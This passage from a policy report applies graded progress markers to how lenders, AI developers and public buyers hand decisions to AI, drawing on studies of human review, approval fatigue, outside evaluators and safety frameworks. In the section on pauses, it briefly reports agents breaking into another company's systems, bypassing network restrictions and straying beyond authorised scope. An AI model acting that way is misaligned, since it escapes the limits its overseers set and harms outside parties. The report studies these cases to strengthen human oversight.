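1. telling the federation which kinds of refusal a person still reads
2. keeping a register of the credit decisions they have handed to AI, with a named manager against each
3. logging, for every refusal, whether an officer opened the file and whether the officer changed the result

Like to see lenders:

4. having officers write down their own judgement on a sample of files before they see the system's
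5. planting files with known mistakes in the review queue and telling the board how many the officers catch
6. publishing how often officers overturn the system, next to an independent estimate of how often it is wrong
7. adding officers, or slowing down approvals, when the queue outgrows the people reading it

Love to see lenders:

8. declining to hand over a further decision that a competitor has already handed over, and recording why
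9. rehearsing taking the work back, by having officers run part of the lending without the system
10. asking the regulator to hold every lender to the same standard of human review

The register resembles the inventory of AI systems in the playbook for the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants a specific person or team to maintain the inventory, which should answer questions such as how many models are in use. The lenders' register lists decisions instead of systems. One scoring system may both refuse loans and set credit limits, and an officer who pastes a borrower's accounts into a chatbot delegates a judgement that appears in no inventory. The register could also have columns for three things that *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, recommends recording: who justifies the assessment of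 a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

The rehearsal has a weaker precedent. NIST advises organisations to plan how they would decommission a system, including what depends on it and how the business would carry on. It also advises them to record whether whoever receives complaints has the authority to limit or stop the system's use. Such a plan can go out of date without anyone noticing. For example, if the officers who knew how to read a set of accounts have left, the lender would find out early in a rehearsal.

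The three grades usually reflect how deep a change goes, but here they also reflect how much a lender loses if its rival does not follow. Keeping a register takes a few days of staff time. A lender that refuses a delegation its competitor has already made can lose a great deal, as the lender that held out alone did. A federation that expected such refusals in the first year would be asking its partners to take losses for the good of the whole market. The request to the regulator is the only marker that could prevent those losses, because a rule would bind the rival as well. It belongs among the markers for lenders, even though the regulator would enforce the rule, because Earl and colleagues allow markers to describe how partners deal with the people they hope to influence.

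The overturn rate is probably the figure lenders would most resist publishing. Each overturned refusal is a mistake the system made, and a lender that publishes honestly may look worse than one that does not check. Lenders could instead give their figures to the federation, which would publish a single figure for all of them. The team would then reword the marker, and could no longer see from outside which lender is getting worse.

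### Two markers to reject

A first workshop could easily produce "lenders show less dependence on AI". It identifies the worry accurately but is a poor marker, because it describes a state rather than an action. Two observers could also reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. A lender that processes fewer applications in a recession uses its software less, but its remaining staff may be unable to assess a borrower without it. Another lender may run every file through the system while its officers practise unaided each month. If the participants were asked what they would see on a visit if dependence had fallen, they would probably describe something like the rehearsal.

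"Lenders adopt a policy on human oversight" looks better because it describes an action that is easy to verify, but a lender can adopt a policy in an afternoon without any officer opening a file. Adopting one also doesn't put a lender at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a lender that plans to cut its review team next month is as likely to do it as one that plans to keep its team, and the marker doesn't distinguish between them. Many of the actions that NIST suggests begin with establishing a policy, including one to counteract market incentives that get in the way of managing risk. A lender could write that policy and still face the incentive, because it comes from competing lenders.

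Policies can have a place in a set of markers. *Outcome Mapping* (MacDonald and Simister, 2024), a guide for the charity INTRAC, lists "developing policies and protocols" under "like to see" in its example of a partner organisation learning to work with communities. The same set includes markers for whether the organisation meets regularly to consider what communities say and whether it changes projects as a result, so a policy with no effect would soon be noticed. The lending team could likewise pair a policy marker with one such as "credit managers turn down a proposal and cite the policy as the reason".

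### How much people still check

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share in which a person wrote something in a review fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. The data come from the company's own records rather than people's memories, and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

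The cause seems to have been the volume of code to review. By the end of the period the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Reviewers were not more lenient with AI's work. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The markers for lenders therefore include one on staffing, since training reviewers to be more sceptical would have done little to help people with twice as much to read.

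He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They are cautious about concluding that much of the lost review had added little, because these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain, and because the company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending. Their estimate of how much AI raised output compares each developer before and after adoption, but the review figures show only a trend in one firm.

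Evidence from open-source software is more mixed. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that those from four out of five agents drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review commentary per line of code fell as output grew, and was far lower for automated accounts. Volunteer projects may have nobody to do a second review, so their figures are a poor guide to what firms with managers and paid staff would do.

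All of these measurements cover programmers, whose tools record every approval. A lender may have no record of whether an officer opened a file before a refusal went out. For lenders, then, keeping a log of when officers open files comes before almost every other marker in the set, and it costs little enough to expect early.

Deployers in other fields have not generally let their systems run unattended. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of them ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Many deployers might already meet the easier markers, so a team that wants to see change should find out where its partners start before it sets the grades.

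### Approving and interrupting agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier cited 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

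An Anthropic study of how people use its agents is slightly more useful. Resilient Cyber reports that users let the agent proceed without any approvals about 20% of the time in their first 50 sessions, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions. Notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki, a wiki, add that users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, these users let the agent work on its own for longer and step in when something looks unusual.

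A marker that counted approvals would have shown this as a steady loss of oversight, when people may only have changed how they oversee. It is also possible that experienced users set longer and harder tasks, which go wrong more often, or that users who distrusted the agent left early and dropped out of the figures. Counting approvals can't distinguish between these explanations. This is a reason for the lenders to avoid markers such as "officers approve each refusal", which a tired officer can meet by approving 200 refusals in a morning without reviewing them.

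Anthropic has since made the mode without routine permission requests the default on several of its plans. It says that this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the customers who chose the mode may already have been more productive. Still, a manager who reads them will wonder whether approving each step will put the firm behind competitors that do not. The change of default also shows how a firm can delegate more without deciding to, since a lender could hand over a decision by installing an update unless somebody keeps the register up to date when the software changes.

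### Whether review catches errors

The case for keeping loan officers depends partly on whether they notice mistakes. Studies of people checking work that an AI system has already finished are discouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

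Scores may be worse than drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. They anchored on the number, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. A loan officer who opens a file headed "refuse, 31 out of 100" is in much the same position, which is why officers should write down their own judgement before seeing the score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build, defend and test software, recommends the same practice, along with planted faults and regular unaided work.

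Other evidence favours people who work with AI. When a US debtor does not respond to a debt collector's lawsuit, a court may give judgment by default, but someone has to check that the collector's paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited the relevant passages for each requirement. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and between 24% and 34% faster than those who did not. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off. The results may differ from those of the other studies because the assistant pointed people to the documents, whereas the physicians had a finished text in front of them. Lenders might gain more from redesigning the screen than from hiring another officer.

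The number of files that people read is therefore a poor measure of oversight, and a target of reading every refusal would waste effort. How much reading a lender needs also depends on how well its software picks out doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A lender using the second system could read about a quarter fewer files than one using the first, with the same reliability.

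The overturn rate is also hard to interpret on its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". A rate above zero is ambiguous, because lax officers with a poor system can produce almost the same figure as excellent officers with a good one. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 80 of them. Officers who caught mistakes at the rate of Biro's physicians would overturn between 20 and 27 refusals, or 2% to 2.7%, assuming they never overturned a correct one. If better software was wrong about only 20 and the officers caught every mistake, the rate would again be 2%.

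That is why the marker puts an estimate of the system's error rate beside the overturn rate, which takes some effort to produce in lending. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it turned down would have. It can instead have a second officer, who has not seen the score, review a random sample of refusals from scratch. This finds misread accounts and missing documents, but not errors that both officers would make.

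Planted files give a more direct answer if there are enough of them. If a lender plants 20 and its officers catch five, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. With 200 planted and 50 caught, the range narrows to roughly 19% to 32%. A small lender might need a year or more to plant that many without overloading the queue, which is another reason to leave dates off the marker.

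If the tests eventually showed that the software made fewer mistakes than any officer and that officers made its results worse, the case for routine human reading would be weak for applicants, and the federation ought to revise the markers that require it at the next review. The other markers would still apply, because gradual disempowerment concerns who keeps control, and a lender could be accurate for years while losing the ability to change course. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up with weaker understanding and poorer debugging skills. Officers who train beside a scoring system may likewise never learn to assess a borrower, and rehearsals would then matter more as the software improved.

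Bodkin and colleagues also propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they cannot, work on it stops. The paper cites evidence from 1996 that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. A lender could adapt the test by asking the manager named in the register to explain ten recent refusals to the board.

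### What EU law would make visible

The most relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act fall on deployers of "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers have postponed them. Under Article 26, these deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Some deployers, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight arrangements in that assessment, and notify the authorities of the result. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as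 credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Deployers already have some obligations, but these would not show the federation whether anyone reads a refusal. The Act has banned certain uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2026 it has required deployers to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition. The original Act also made deployers responsible for their staff's AI literacy from February 2025, but the European Commission proposed removing that duty from firms in its draft of the amending law, so a team should check the final wording before relying on the duty.

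Much of the lending in this example may fall outside the high-risk duties. The Act's list covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, which includes sole traders but not limited companies, and many of the federation's members will be companies. Bodkin and colleagues point out a different gap in the United States, where the 2026 revision of the bank supervisors' guidance on managing models excludes generative and agentic AI.

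Where the EU duties apply, they would give a regulator much of the evidence for the easier markers. A lender would have to know which of its systems are high-risk, decide who oversees them and keep logs, and an inspector might be able to tell from the logs whether anybody opened the files. Outsiders would see less, because a lender would not have to publish its logs or how often its staff overrule the system. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that overseers can understand its capabilities and limitations, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, it does not specify well how far that understanding must go. The deployer duties do not require a lender to plant errors, rehearse without the system or turn down a delegation that a competitor has made, so the federation would still have to ask lenders about those markers.

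## What developers would do differently

Developers take part in competitive delegation by selling systems that can take over decisions from a customer's staff, and by handing parts of their own research to AI while their rivals do the same. Product managers decide how a system behaves when a customer installs it, and research leaders decide what AI may do in the laboratory.

### Selling systems that decide

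A firm that sells scoring software to lenders faces much the same choice as they do. It can ship the software set to refer doubtful refusals to a loan officer, or turn that setting off and advertise answers within a minute. If lenders compete on speed, the second version will sell better, and a vendor that would rather keep the referral may lose customers until it gives in. The nearest documented case is Anthropic's change of default in Claude Code, though pressure from rivals may have had little to do with it.

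Developers can also see how customers use their products. Anthropic sorts uses of its Claude models into automation, where the AI does the task directly, and augmentation, where it works with the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), automation made up 43% of use in early 2025. Dataconomy reports that in a later edition of the index, the share was roughly 50% among consumers and significantly higher among businesses. These figures don't show whether anybody checked the result. For example, a lender might have AI write every refusal and still have an officer read each file first.

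### Delegating their own research

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude writes much of the code while engineers direct and review it. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has since become the constraint on Anthropic's work. Review also became the constraint at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and managers there responded by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

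The most detailed outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The index used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

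Research can speed up without people handing over decisions. METR's interviewees said they used the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Whether this is competitive delegation depends on the two comparisons from the lending example. The first is whether a developer does better to follow a rival that delegates. Anthropic's reasoning suggests that it does, since the company argues that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. The second is whether developers would all prefer to keep human judgement, and the evidence on this is mixed. Several developers have backed calls for the industry to slow down together, but a company can want slower progress without wanting people to do more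 of the research. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so delegation is a goal of the company rather than something its rivals have forced on it.

A team should therefore privately ask research leaders, as well as the lenders' managers, whether they would leave more decisions to people if their rivals did too.

### An outcome challenge and eight markers for developers

In this illustration, the invented government AI institute runs the programme, and frontier developers are one type of boundary partner. Its engineers already meet developers before each release. The outcome challenge might read:

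> The programme intends to see developers who know which of their research decisions AI systems make, and who keep people able to make those decisions. A named person answers for each large training run and can explain it. Developers tell the public how much of their research is led by AI and let outsiders check. They sell systems that customers' staff can overrule. When they cannot understand what their systems have done, they stop until they can. When a competitor hands more of its research over to AI, they judge for themselves whether to do the same and are willing to refuse.

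Expect to see developers:

1. publishing how much of their research AI leads, using the same method each time
2. giving a public reason when they hold back a release or stop a training run

Like to see developers:

3. letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish findings without its approval
4. naming a person who answers for each large training run and can explain, without AI assistance, why it went ahead
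5. selling systems that make decisions with human review switched on, and telling customers which tasks need it
6. publishing how often customers let the systems decide with nobody checking

Love to see developers:

7. holding back a release or a training run because their own staff cannot explain the work behind it
8. keeping a public limit on what they delegate after a rival has dropped its own

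The grades are based on where developers stood in autumn 2026. At least one company had already done something close to each of the first three, but the last two describe conduct that could make a company fall behind its competitors. The engineers probably cannot influence the two product markers through the researchers they know, and would first need to meet the managers who set the defaults.

### Scorecards of voluntary commitments

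Researchers already score developers in a way that resembles rating progress markers. In 2023 and 2024 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies, covering subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

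Companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this area as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two thirds each.

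Some of these points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because their models generated neither. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, an outcome journal could record both the partnerships and the limit on detection.

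The scorecard also has no baseline. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote it, had already raised this problem in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). He said it was unclear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. They scored the companies' promises rather than their conduct, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave partial credit. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

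A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. This is useful to a team writing an outcome challenge, since a marker based on a peer's promise is harder to dismiss as impossible. But the promise is only weak evidence that the marker is achievable, because companies outside the frontier may promise more when they face less pressure to deliver.

Each study applies one set of outside standards to every company, whereas the institute would negotiate its markers with each developer. A developer might accept a marker on evaluators but refuse one on customers' use of its products. The institute could learn from that refusal what the developer is unwilling to do, which it couldn't learn from a low score.

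### How much research AI leads, and who answers for it

Anthropic has come closest to the first marker. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it introduced an R&D Automation Index and said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate it could move the index even if the research stayed the same.

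AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Two companies could both report a 26% share, one because AI runs routine tests and the other because AI chooses which models to train. The institute would need to know which decisions AI leads, just as the lenders' register would show which credit decisions it leads.

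Self-reports are a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

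Anthropic lets outsiders dispute its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the later evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands under its own policy.

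METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

His argument is convenient for a company with trade secrets, but it also raises a real problem for the marker. A developer that explained how it had delegated its research would help rivals do the same. Even the percentage alone might prompt a rival's managers to ask why theirs was lower. The marker therefore covers how much research AI leads, and leaves the methods to evaluators who can keep them confidential.

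There is much less evidence on who answers for training runs. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes such a post. At OpenAI, a board committee can review management's decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. But across the twelve frameworks, it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. A named executive might also approve a training run after reading only an AI system's summary. The marker therefore includes an explanation without AI assistance, adapted from the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

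### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

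Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting. Accenture's independence is doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial dealings with the laboratories they assess.

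The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

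On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some model architecture details. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms, and evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

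Anthropic therefore carried out much of its pledge within about five weeks. METR's report on research speed does not test the new terms, because that work began earlier and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The embedded team's first reports will be better evidence.

OpenAI was further behind. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October the company was still finalising contracts with assessors and had just dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but either way the remaining staff may become more reluctant to talk to evaluators. The institute should record the dismissals beside the pledge, since even an on-site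 evaluator learns little if employees are afraid to talk.

### Pauses and withheld releases

Most of the documented conduct on the second marker is OpenAI's. During a security test in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* says it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

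OpenAI paused training of its top models again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the decision to an agent that bypassed network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

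A developer that stops work at some commercial cost and says why meets the second marker. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test that OpenAI's staff could understand. The seventh marker would apply if Astra had passed every test and OpenAI had paused because nobody there could explain how Astra's predecessors had designed it. None of the pauses described here had that reason.

### Moving backwards

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, took effect in February 2026 without the company's earlier commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge addressed accidents and misuse, but Anthropic dropped it for competitive reasons. This is the clearest case documented here of a developer changing what it would do because of what rivals might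 do. Dropping the pledge would count as a step backwards on the eighth marker if it had covered delegation.

Other companies have also weakened their promises. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025 the company committed to having outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind weakened its framework too. Unlike these two companies, Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, so outsiders can at least dispute its reasoning.

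Companies can also weaken their standards by setting them relative to one another. Under several frameworks, companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards collectively. If each developer may take as much risk as the most careless one, all of them can end up at that level without breaking a promise.

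Even a promise that nobody revises may have little effect. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published the safety framework they had also promised.

Graded markers suggest that partners move from the first grade to the third, but the team's low, medium and high ratings can also fall. Anthropic moved backward on pausing in February and forward on evaluators in October. If the institute combined the ratings into one score, the two might cancel out and the journal would show no change. It should rate each marker separately and record the reason for every fall, because a promise withdrawn under pressure from rivals needs a different response from one withdrawn because it proved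 unworkable.

### Which risk the conduct answers

Most of this conduct was a response to accidents or misuse. One way to tell is to ask whether the reason for the conduct would remain if every model did exactly what its developer intended and nobody misused it. The answers below are judgements made for this illustration.

| Conduct | Main reason | Would the reason remain? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Agents got past security controls | No |
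| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authorised scope | No |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Outsiders can check risks and safety practices | Partly, because evaluators can also see who takes decisions |
| Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads | The public can follow how fast AI takes over the work | Yes |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | Rivals might pull ahead | Yes, but the change adds to the pressure |

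Steps developers take to address accidents can still help with structural risk for a time. While OpenAI's training was on hold, the company delegated less and showed that it could stop. But such a pause ends when engineers fix the fault. Better-behaved models would also make managers more willing to hand research over to them, so progress on preventing accidents could speed up delegation.

Inside access is more promising, because evaluators can look at more than a model's test results. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about how it builds and deploys models. The institute could ask them to record, for a sample of training runs, who made the decision and what that person had read. This would take Anthropic little effort and would produce the first outside evidence on the fourth marker.

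Safety frameworks rarely have room for structural risk. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI once had a workstream for adding new categories of risk to its framework, but later dropped the commitment. A small marker such as "researchers are adding the loss of human judgement to the list of risks they track" could be worth negotiating, although a developer could easily meet it only on paper, as a lender could with an oversight policy.

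### What the law makes visible

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. This matters for delegated research, which relies on models that the public cannot use. Stelling and colleagues note that developers risk fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

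In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code mainly covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Much of the evidence goes to officials rather than the public, so a government AI institute with good contacts in Brussels may learn more than a research institute would.

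Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as going beyond the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), duties to disclose information to the state and to protect whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers start on 1 January 2028.

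According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards for preventing catastrophes, such as mass casualties from AI-assisted weapons or from a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer can therefore take a promise out of the audit by removing it from its framework. The developer could also pass with AI leading all of its research, if its framework allowed this.

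The audits may come late for research delegation. In November 2026, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident in that assessment. The first audit duties begin two months after that period ends.

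## What procurers and professional bodies would do differently

Procurers and professional bodies set terms that other organisations have to meet, which can reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A lender that keeps its loan officers pays for them itself, and a developer that holds back a release loses sales. But if a procurement office requires human review in every bid, a software company that builds it in no longer loses the contract to one that leaves it out. If a professional body makes all its members read what they sign, those who already do so are less likely to lose work to those who don't.

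Such terms would change the incentives in the invented lending example, where each lender gained 2 million a year by dropping its officers, whatever its rival did. Suppose a public agency pays lenders to run a loan scheme and hires only those whose officers read refusals. If losing that work costs a lender 3 million a year, a lender that drops its officers makes 9 million instead of 12 when its rival keeps them, and 5 million instead of 8 when its rival drops them too. A lender that keeps its officers makes 10 million in the first case and 6 million in the second, so keeping them now pays better in both. This works only because the scheme is worth more to a lender than the 2 million it would save by dropping its officers.

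The agency could just as easily hire only lenders that answer within a minute, which would speed up delegation. A team that works with a buyer or a professional body has to watch what that organization asks for as well as how many others it affects.

### Where a buyer can act

The US government and the European Commission have both recently issued terms for public buyers of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers contracts that federal agencies have put out to bid since the end of September 2025, and extensions of older contracts since then. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a voluntary text that buyers can attach to their contracts. The Commission calls it a working document that does not reflect its official position.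 The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* adds a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk.

A buyer has the most freedom when it writes the specification, before any company has bid. At this stage, OMB tells agencies to bring together people from fields such as law, IT and civil rights, and to judge whether the system is likely to have "high-impact" uses. These are uses where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on, for example, somebody's safety or access to credit. Where practicable, the agency must tell bidders if it expects such uses. High-impact uses are covered by a companion memorandum, which according to the National Law Review requires, among other things, adequate human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and a halt to any use that doesn't meet the requirements.

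The EU clauses go into more detail about oversight, requiring the supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. However, the annex where the buyer should describe the actual measures is blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". He expects that only a few very skilled buyers could fill in the annexes, and that the rest would accept whatever suppliers propose. A programme could help with the drafting. The invented research institute, for example, could write the oversight annex for scan-reading software and offer it to the procurement office at its next workshop.

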